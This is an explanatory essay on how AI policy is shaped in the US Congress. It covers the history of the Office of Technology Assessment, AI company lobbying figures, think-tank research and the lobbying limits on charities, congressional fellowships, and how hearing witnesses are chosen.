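# Think Tanks and Congressional Testimony as Ways to Govern AI from Outside the Companies

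## Who makes AI policy in the United States, and why Congress asks outsiders for advice

In the United States, Congress, the president, federal agencies and the fifty states all make rules for artificial intelligence. Few people in those institutions have built or studied an AI system, so they take advice, much of it from the companies that the rules would bind. Some advice comes from people outside government and industry. Many of them work at think tanks, which are usually non-profit organisations that produce research and proposals for policymakers. Others are academics or campaigners. They publish their work and testify before legislative committees, which means submitting a written statement, usually also speaking in person, and then answering questions.

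Much of the argument is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These models can write software, summarise a contract or carry out long computer tasks without being designed specifically for any of this. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Statutes, orders and promises

A federal law, or statute, starts as a bill that a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces. The bill goes to a committee, a group of members responsible for a subject such as commerce, science or the courts. Most bills go no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to hold a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end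 debate. Both chambers have to pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not completed this process by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

A statute can create an office, but the office can open only if Congress also funds it in a separate appropriations act, normally passed once a year. The office that Congress created to advise it on technology still exists in law but has no funding and does not operate.

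A statute binds everyone it covers until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order, which is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, is quicker to issue but weaker. It can put duties on a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can quickly cancel it. President Trump repealed President Biden's very long order on AI as soon as he returned to office, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). A voluntary commitment is weaker still, but it appeals because it requires no vote. A company promises to do something, often alongside its rivals and at a government's request, and faces no statutory fine for breaking the promise itself.

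States also pass laws, and one large state's law can work as a national rule for a product sold everywhere. Congress can displace such laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The current Congress has at least 99, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. R Street holds that Congress must authorise some preemption. It also predicted in 2025 that disputes over preemption and legal liability would delay a broad AI law, as they had delayed a national privacy law despite bipartisan support, and that prediction has held up well so far.

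### Outside the companies, or in them

Civilian governance is the shaping of AI rules by people who hold no public office and are not part of a frontier developer, the military, or an intelligence agency. Examples include a think-tank researcher who drafts model legislation and a professor who testifies before a Senate committee. They can give advice, but they cannot vote on the bill, look inside a company without its permission, or make anyone read what they wrote. They influence policy only through other people, usually a lawmaker or an aide who finds the advice useful. Their effect is hard to measure because the lawmaker might have done the same thing anyway.

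Direct lab engagement means trying to make AI safer by working in or with a frontier developer (a "lab", in the industry's term) as an employee, contracted evaluator or adviser. An engineer on a safety team may see a model months before the public does, and can sometimes change how colleagues train the next one. A congressional witness can at best hope for a law some years later, though that law would bind both the engineer's employer and its competitors. Insiders can act sooner, but they depend on the company, which controls their salary or contract and usually also what they may publish. Many people do both kinds of work during their careers.

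### Why Congress knows so little about AI

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that professionalising a legislature of amateurs is a very old problem. Voters elect people from all walks of life, few of whom are scientists. In a parliamentary system the civil service develops much of the policy, whereas the American system leaves Congress to write the laws. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank on the right, says that congressional aides increasingly come to him with some version of "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further instructions.

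Congress also has fewer staff to learn about subjects like AI than it once had. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that Congress had commissioned through its research service, reported that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Members' personal offices were struggling to keep up with messages from constituents, which left fewer aides to work on policy. Hiring AI specialists is especially hard because Nvidia, Google and OpenAI can offer pay and stock that no congressional office could match.

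Company briefings fill the gap, and observers disagree about how bad that is. In *Debatable* (Chalfant 2026), a set of short arguments on the question, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a defence and security think tank, says that governments often do not know what questions to ask. He adds that companies have distinct knowledge of what their models can do and how well tests of those models work, and that rules that ignored this knowledge could fail or do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, replies that AI companies should be subject to regulation and should not write it, but he also thinks the government should collect as much information from them as it can. Both want lawmakers to know what the companies know, but lawmakers currently lack publicly paid staff with the skill to check it.

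### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed its own experts to advise it on science and technology. The push for them began in 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging a scientific programme relied on advice from the people who had conceived it, "the very scientists who will spend the money". The Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), collects a decade of similar speeches. Those members were concerned about the executive branch, whose agencies brought their own experts to hearings. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Much the same argument applies when the experts work for AI companies.

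The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) inside the legislative branch to give Congress early indications of a technology's likely good and bad effects. Only the chair of a congressional committee, the office's governing board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. A chair could act alone, or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members.

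The board was the main guard against partisanship. It had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, and the director as a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, while no think tank has subpoena power. A separate advisory council included ten members of the public and the heads of Congress's two other research agencies at the time.

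A full assessment generally took 18 months or longer. Staff brought in contractors with specialist knowledge, since no permanent workforce could cover every technology, and put experts and interested parties who disagreed on the same panels. The finished report set out options and their consequences but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended this restraint, arguing that many members want a trustworthy account of their choices rather than someone telling them what to do. The office produced about 750 publications in its 23 years, including background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

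The Office of Technology Assessment was slow to win trust. By 1977 its first director and the board's Republican vice chair had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) credits the office's recovery to greater distance from politics. The board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights as far as he could.

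In 1984 the Pentagon asked the Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw a paper that doubted President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles, and the office refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff of putting the political aim of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. Three reviewers picked by Gibbons, the office's director, commended the paper, but Heritage said they were already unsympathetic to missile defence. The same Heritage publication also praised the office's quality controls and said the office performed an important function for Congress. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the missile work "pernicious and distorted".

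Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, promising smaller government in their Contract With America. Congress then cut off funding for its Office of Technology Assessment, which had a 1995 budget of $21.3 million, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

The official argument for closing the office was that it duplicated other agencies' work. The Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time. Representative Ron Packard, who steered the spending bill, called the office's staff good professionals but said other agencies did the same work. Behind this argument lay two older complaints, that reports often arrived after Congress had already decided and that, in the view of many Republicans, they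 leaned left. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's life, so some suspicion was to be expected whatever the reports contained.

Duplication looks like the weakest of these charges. The Senate's own appropriations committee said in 1995 that the two agencies had quite different purposes and methods, and that a merger would damage the research service. Congress then spent much of the next quarter-century rebuilding a smaller version of the function elsewhere, which suggests that other agencies had not been performing it. The complaint about speed is harder to answer. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants the office back, attributes its closure to too few members ever having used it. The office answered to committee chairs and a board of twelve, and had few supporters when the vote came.

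### What is left, and the case for starting again

Two agencies carry on part of the work. The Congressional Research Service had about 600 staff in 2020, some 320 of them analysts and attorneys. They answer questions from members and committees, mostly within hours, days or weeks, but Congress has never given them the job of assessing technologies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, has had that job in some form since 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's urging, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team with 49 staff and a plan for as many as 140. The team now has more than 100, according to Transformer. Kosar calls it "better than nothing". Critics point out that GAO works like an auditor and that its reports give members fewer policy options than the old office did. Privately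 funded fellowships supply some of the missing expertise by placing technologists in congressional offices, and committees get more from whoever agrees to testify.

The 1972 act is still law, so an appropriation alone could reopen the old office. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. In the latest attempt, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to set up a Congressional Office of Technology, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the two existing agencies. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. The bill does not specify an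 amount of funding, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses.

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argue first that Congress needs independent advice. It should not have to depend on "the sparknotes from a salesman", as the Federation of American Scientists puts it in *I Want My OTA* (2026). The sponsors argue more broadly in Rep. Don Beyer's press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), that no member can be competent in all the technologies Congress votes on. Representative Sean Casten says there that he trusts his own judgement on energy but not on cybersecurity or gene drives. Support is not limited to Democrats. In 2018, R Street published a proposal by Kosar and Zach Graves to revive the office.

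The objections have changed since 1995. Few people now say that Congress has all the technical help it needs, but skeptics doubt that a new office would last or that anybody would use it. Michael McCord, who sat on the National Academy of Public Administration's panel, told Congress that it had declined to bring the office back for 25 years. His panel preferred to strengthen the existing agencies and add a small advisory office to help committees recruit people able to use technical advice. A 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise described the core problem as a gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If that is right, another supplier of reports will do little good on its own.

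The new bill's two-week deadline answers the complaint about slowness, but it also invites the charge of duplication again, because the Congressional Research Service already provides quick answers. The old office's distinctive product was the long study, and *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's farewell publication, claimed that greater depth set the office apart from its sister agencies. With enough money for staff, a new office could perhaps produce both quick answers and long studies. The old budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars, and Graves thinks an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million. Supporters most recently requested $6 million.

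### What the companies spend

Meta, the owner of Facebook, spends roughly $6 million on lobbying every three months. Lobbying means paying people to press a case with officials, and federal law requires companies to disclose their spending on it every quarter. Eight large technology companies spent a combined $71 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. The table gives the figures for six companies with a large stake in AI, including Anthropic, which was not one of the eight.

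| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | almost $6 million |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | about $3 million | $1.97 million |

The 2025 figure for Anthropic is derived from Transformer, which puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined spending at $6 million. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In that quarter the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest of the three in relative terms this year, and it spent more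 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

The newest lobbying disclosures cover July to September 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. POGO puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. POGO evidently counts more spending than Issue One does. Its figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. Both counts show spending rising, but their figures should not be combined in one series.

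After adjusting for inflation, the eight companies together spend over 50% more on lobbying than Congress used to spend on its old office for technical advice. Meta's $26 million alone does not exceed the office's $22 million once the older figure is converted to today's dollars. The companies' totals cover everything they lobby about, including child safety and trade, so the share that concerns AI is smaller. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and opponents of the industry hire lobbyists too. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Still, the figures show that the companies have a presence in Congress, where an aide who needs an explanation of AI at short notice can get one from a company's representative for free.

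Election spending is separate and larger. AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups allied with the industry ahead of the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

### The rules in December 2026

No federal statute yet sets general safety rules for frontier developers. Federal policy consists mostly of voluntary commitments, chiefly the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*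 (December 2026). The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state regulation of AI, which Issue One calls a moratorium, but an executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Only Congress could replace these laws with a national standard. Some of the federal proposals on frontier AI would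 override state laws and others would leave stronger ones standing, but Congress has passed none of them.

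## What think tanks do in AI policy

Think tanks identify problems with AI, propose what the government could do about them, and turn those ideas into legal language that a member of Congress can introduce as a bill. Once a rule is in force, they explain it to the people it affects and sometimes check whether it worked. They and other non-profits also train congressional aides and pay for some of the experts who work in congressional offices.

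### From a count to a bill

Describing a problem with data is the most modest of these jobs, and often the most useful to an aide in a hurry. Issue One, for example, publishes quarterly totals of company lobbying. Anybody could add up the companies' disclosures, but few people would. Similarly, Damien Charlotin built a database of legal decisions that mention problems with generative AI, such as a brief that cites cases a chatbot made up. It held 891 decisions by early 2026, according to Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). That is enough to show that the problem is real, but not what share of AI-assisted briefs have such problems, because nobody lists the ones without them.

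The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* sets out a policy option for handling dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that serve both ordinary and harmful purposes. Congress would require developers of advanced models to send their test results for these abilities to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also controls exports. Officials would sort the reports and pass them on, and agencies chosen by Congress would then bring companies and outside groups together to respond. This proposal is more useful to a legislator than a general warning about dangerous AI because it specifies who reports what, and to which office. The Federation has also asked Congress for a programme inside the Education Department's research institute to speed up studies of AI teaching tools.

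Drafting bills is harder from outside Congress. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers at NASA, worked on AI bills inside the Senate as a visiting adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. She listed ideas for bills, Kelly told her which he preferred, and a team developed those. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have directed the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy and run a public campaign on what AI can and cannot do. Kelly, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced it in July 2024. It did not pass, and a version combined with another AI education bill followed in May 2025.

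### Did the chip controls hurt American companies?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some chipmaking machines. Critics argued that these export controls could stifle innovation at the companies that lost the sales. Visiting fellow Andreas Schumacher tested this argument in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign and defence policy institute in Washington.

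He studied the 30 companies whose stocks made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index on 30 September 2024. For each he collected spending on research and development (R&D), patent filings, and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. He used the transcripts to group the companies. Some had said they were affected by the May 2019 restrictions on sales to the Chinese company Huawei, some by the October 2022 controls, and two by both. The rest served as the comparison group.

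For each measure, Schumacher compared a company's total R&D spending and patent filings in the two years before with the two years after. He then averaged the results within each group, weighting companies equally so that the largest would not dominate the average.

| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| R&D after the 2019 Huawei restrictions | about +30% | about +30% |
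| Patent filings after the 2019 restrictions | +21% | +12% |
| R&D after the 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |
| Patent filings after the 2022 controls | not yet public | not yet public |

In the calls that followed the Huawei restrictions, Schumacher found no executive who reported declining innovation because of them. He concludes that there is no substantial evidence so far that the controls hindered these companies' ability to innovate. That conclusion fits his findings, but one of the report's headings, "Study Found No Impact", goes further than the data can support.

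The 2022 comparison is the weak point. If it measured the effect of the controls, they would have raised research spending by 41 percentage points, which Schumacher does not suggest. Something else produced most of that gap, and he identifies the most likely cause himself, which is the AI boom. The 2022 controls covered chips for AI data centres and the equipment to make them, so they affected the companies best placed to profit from the boom. If the boom alone would have raised those companies' R&D by 80% and the controls reduced that increase by 12 percentage points, the table would look the same.

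He gives three more possible explanations. The first is that governments in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea were promising chip subsidies at the time, which, like the boom, could have hidden real harm. The other two are that the companies kept their most innovative customers and suppliers, and that they had large market shares and profits to draw on. If these two are right, there may have been little harm.

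The choice of companies probably also makes the result look better than it is. Companies in a leading stock index in September 2024 were mostly doing well at the time, and one that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out. Executives also have strong reasons to sound confident on earnings calls. R&D spending is an imperfect measure of innovation, since it includes money spent on redesigning chips so that they can still be sold in China. The 2019 comparison is more convincing, because the restrictions were not aimed at the one part of the market that was about to grow rapidly.

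Schumacher points out that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied export controls across all industries since 1997 and found falls in share prices, bank lending, profitability and employment. The two results are compatible because a company can lose revenue and still protect its research budget, at least for two years. Neither result shows whether the controls held back China, which was their purpose. Patent applications become public about 18 months after filing, so it has been possible to fill in the missing row of the table since the spring of 2026.

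### Explaining a rule

CSIS had already explained the 2022 controls when they were new, which is a different job from evaluating them. The government had disclosed one part of the policy that September, and it looked self-defeating. If Nvidia and AMD could not sell their best chips in China, critics said, Chinese chip designers would finally get the customers they had never been able to win. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* argues that the full rules, which came out on 7 October, answered this objection by closing off the alternatives as well:

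- China could no longer buy the best AI chips. The restriction covered chips that performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of exchange matters when thousands of chips work together in a data centre, and including it left chips for video-game consoles alone.
- Chinese companies could not easily design substitutes. American-based companies dominated chip-design software, and any factory in the world that made advanced AI chips for a Chinese designer risked losing its American equipment.
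- China could not easily make advanced chips at home, because the rules restricted the equipment for it. The cut-off for processors was roughly the 16-nanometre generation, which Intel had moved beyond in 2014. Memory chips had cut-offs of their own.
- China would struggle to build that equipment itself, because the rules also restricted the American components.

Sellers could still apply for a licence, but officials had told them to expect a refusal, so CSIS calls the requirement a ban in practice.

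An aide could have found the thresholds in the rule. CSIS's explanation added the connection between them, which made sense of a policy that had looked foolish for a month. It also contained a good deal of interpretation. The phrase "strangling with an intent to kill" is CSIS's reading of the government's aims, not an official description. Readers can't check that reading against the rule as they can the thresholds, so they have to trust the analyst's judgement.

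### Kinds of organisation

The term "think tank" covers organisations that have little in common. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which played a part in the chip controls, belongs to Georgetown University. A university centre shares the standing of its parent institution, and its staff are usually researchers first. RAND is a contract research institute, where government agencies and other clients commission much of the work. Clients can get detailed answers from such an institute, but they also choose the questions it answers for them.

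Other institutes are open about their political outlook. R Street favours free markets and proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The Foundation for American Innovation is on the right, and the AI Now Institute, on the left, wants to curb the power of the largest technology companies. Their conclusions are usually predictable, which can make their work easier to use. An aide who reads both R Street's and AI Now's analysis of a bill will probably learn the best arguments on each side, and any factual claim they agree on is likely to be correct.

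Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that exists to change the law and does research to support that goal. Technical evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI run experiments on AI models, so they can contribute measurements that policy analysts cannot, if they have access to the models. CSIS is a general institute for foreign and security policy that covers AI among many other subjects, so it fits none of these descriptions very well.

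Some people have held roles at more than one of these organisations. Jason Matheny founded CSET and went on to run RAND, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Two former CSET staff became leading figures at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technologists in government, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board. An aide who consults all three may therefore be getting fewer than three independent opinions.

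### What a charity may say to Congress

Most American think tanks are charities under tax law. They pay no income tax and their donors can deduct what they give, but in return the law limits their lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges this case by case and counts volunteers' time as well as money. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption.

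A charity can choose a clearer test instead, which sets a limit in dollars. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula, from which these examples follow:

| Charity's yearly spending on its mission | Lobbying it may do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

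A charity that goes over its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period. The limit can't exceed $1 million, however large the charity is. Meta spent about 26 times that amount on federal lobbying in 2025.

The limit on lobbying doesn't cover everything a think tank tells Congress, because the definition of lobbying is narrow. Under the tax regulations (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*), a message to a legislator or an aide is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's telephone number. "Specific legislation" includes proposals that nobody has introduced yet, so a think tank cannot avoid the limit by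 promoting its own model bill before it has a sponsor.

Advocacy on agency rules falls outside the definition of lobbying. A charity can press the Commerce Department to tighten the chip controls as often as it likes, because the department is not a legislature. It can also answer the government's public requests for comment. Wagstaff says the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan but only 350 on its plan for AI research, so a good submission on the research plan had much less competition.

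Two exceptions then exclude much of what would still count as lobbying. The first is for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study can firmly support or oppose a bill and still qualify if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In the regulations' pesticide examples, a report that weighs the costs and benefits and ends by calling for a ban qualifies, but a fact sheet that omits experiments with contrary results does not. The report may name the undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exception if it tells readers to write to them.

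The charity can also lose the exception later. If it mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to contact Congress, its spending on the report in the previous six months may count as lobbying, unless it had distributed the report widely without such a letter. The Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*, a guide for charities, recommends the exception as a way to do more advocacy while using less of the lobbying allowance.

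The second exception covers technical advice that a legislative body or committee requests in writing. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* explains the conditions for grant-making foundations, and the regulations for other charities refer to the same provision. The request has to come in the name of the committee, not of one member, and the answer has to be available to every member. The advice does not have to be balanced, and it can include opinions if the committee asked for them or they relate directly to its request.

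### A report, a letter and an invited witness

Schumacher's chip study recommends that the government keep its export controls narrow, review their economic effects regularly and coordinate them with allies. It does not argue for or against any bill, so CSIS could give a copy to every senator without using any of its lobbying allowance. The early warning proposal is harder to classify because it asks Congress to impose a reporting duty on AI developers, which is arguably a specific legislative proposal. If so, the Federation of American Scientists would need the exception for nonpartisan analysis, and would have to show that it had presented the facts on both sides.

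On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate, which was working on a framework for AI. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. A cautious charity would count the letter as lobbying. It lists the minimum that the signatories expect the Senate's framework to contain, which looks very much like a view on a specific proposal, although a lawyer could argue that it is only about a general problem because it names no bill. Neither exception would apply, because the letter presents only one side and no committee had asked for it.

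Counting a signed letter as lobbying would use very little of a charity's lobbying limit. The law limits spending, and signing a letter takes a few hours of staff time, however much attention the Senate pays to it. Some of the signatories may have no limit. Names such as "Center for AI Safety Action Fund" and "Demand Progress Action" usually belong to a separate kind of non-profit, often a charity's sister organisation, which can lobby as much as it wants but whose donors get no tax deduction. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains that such groups still have to report their political activities to the IRS, and that the reports are public.

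A think tank that sends a committee written testimony against a bill on its own initiative is engaged in direct lobbying, and the regulations give a nearly identical example. If the committee had requested the testimony in writing, it would fall under the exception for technical advice. The Alliance for Justice's *The Technical Advice Exception* says the request is often a letter on the committee's letterhead.

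Many requests to think tanks come from a single aide whose boss wants to do something about AI. A think tank can freely explain the technology to the aide, but once it recommends a particular bill, it is lobbying unless it can rely on the exception for nonpartisan analysis. A request from a single member's office does not exempt the think tank from this rule.

### Courses and study trips

Several think tanks teach congressional staff directly. The R Street Institute offers a six-week course that it describes as nonpartisan and as exploring AI policy through a "market-oriented lens" (*Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*). The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer.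 Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, held a three-day course for aides in August 2026, with speakers who included industry leaders, civil society figures and Stanford academics (*Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The industry also educates congressional staff. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026), Shaw reported that the ITI Institute, a technology-industry non-profit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin. They included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were lobbying Congress to preempt state AI laws. The trip's format was much like that of the think tanks' programmes, but the hosts had a direct financial interest in a bill their guests were working on.

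### Fellows in congressional offices

Some programmes go further and place a technologist in a congressional office for a year or more, usually at no cost to the office. Wagstaff held one such fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. The AAAS assembled a "rapid response" group of six AI specialists in 2023, and she flew to Washington 15 days after her interview. She analysed other people's AI bills, developed new ones, met companies and constituents, and trained the office's staff to use AI. The AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. It has continued the AI group as the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to the Vanderbilt University School of Medicine.

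TechCongress, a non-profit that does only this kind of work, placed 15 technologists in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. They advise on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and export controls, and their hosts include the Democratic senator Mark Warner and the Republican representative Julie Fedorchak. TechCongress also offers an AI Safety Fellowship that pays $190,000 a year. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), the Horizon Institute's fellowship lasts up to two years, places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress, and has more than 100 fellows and alumni.

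Horizon has drawn the most criticism, chiefly because of its funders. The Washington Examiner reports that it started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz runs with his wife. Good Ventures, another of the couple's non-profits, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

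Horizon takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but outsiders cannot easily confirm this from its tax filings. The two largest grants it received in the 2024 filings were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money and later recommend where it should go, and the filings name the fund's manager, not the donor. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, so the fellowship programmes are not financially separate from one another.

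In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), critics were concerned that a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict the companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress, which he called "a conflict of interest."

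The Washington Examiner has almost the opposite concern, that the fellows have helped to restrict the industry. It notes that many effective altruists favour strict chip controls and that Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. The newspaper asked his office whether the fellow had shaped the bill and got no answer. Plenty of senators without a Horizon fellow also want to limit chip sales to China, so the timing of the bill is weak evidence that the fellow influenced it.

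Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their beliefs and leaves their work entirely to the host office. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. This is a good answer to the charge that the funders give the fellows orders, for which the critics offer no evidence, but a weaker answer to the concern that funding has an indirect influence. A donor who pays for AI specialists, but not for specialists in labour law or privacy, affects what a short-staffed office has time to work on, even if every fellow is neutral. Fellows who hope for a career in the field also have some reason not to offend the people who fund it.

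Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress has done so at least once, when the House set up and funded its own digital service. TechCongress had paid for a group of fellows in 2020 to help Congress move its work online.

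## How congressional testimony works and who is invited to give it

A think tank can publish a report whenever it likes, but its staff can testify only if a committee invites them. The committee's chair chooses the subject and makes the final decision on witnesses. Chairs often know witnesses' views before inviting them, so the witness list is usually a good guide to what the chair wants the public to hear.

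### Choosing the witnesses

Once the chair has chosen a subject, the committee's staff look for witnesses. Davis (2007), in *House Committee Hearings*, explains that committees pay close attention to which viewpoints to include, who should testify and in what order. House committees normally have to announce a hearing at least a week ahead, and a witness may not get much more notice than the public.

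The minority party on a House committee can call its own witnesses. If most of its members on the committee ask, the committee must add a day of hearings for the people they choose. This right comes from a 1970 law and has been in the House rules since 1971. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*, the joint committee that first proposed it wanted a "minimum safeguard" for the infrequent cases in which only one side got to speak. The minority rarely uses the extra day. In most hearings, the parties negotiate and the majority invites somebody the minority wants (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

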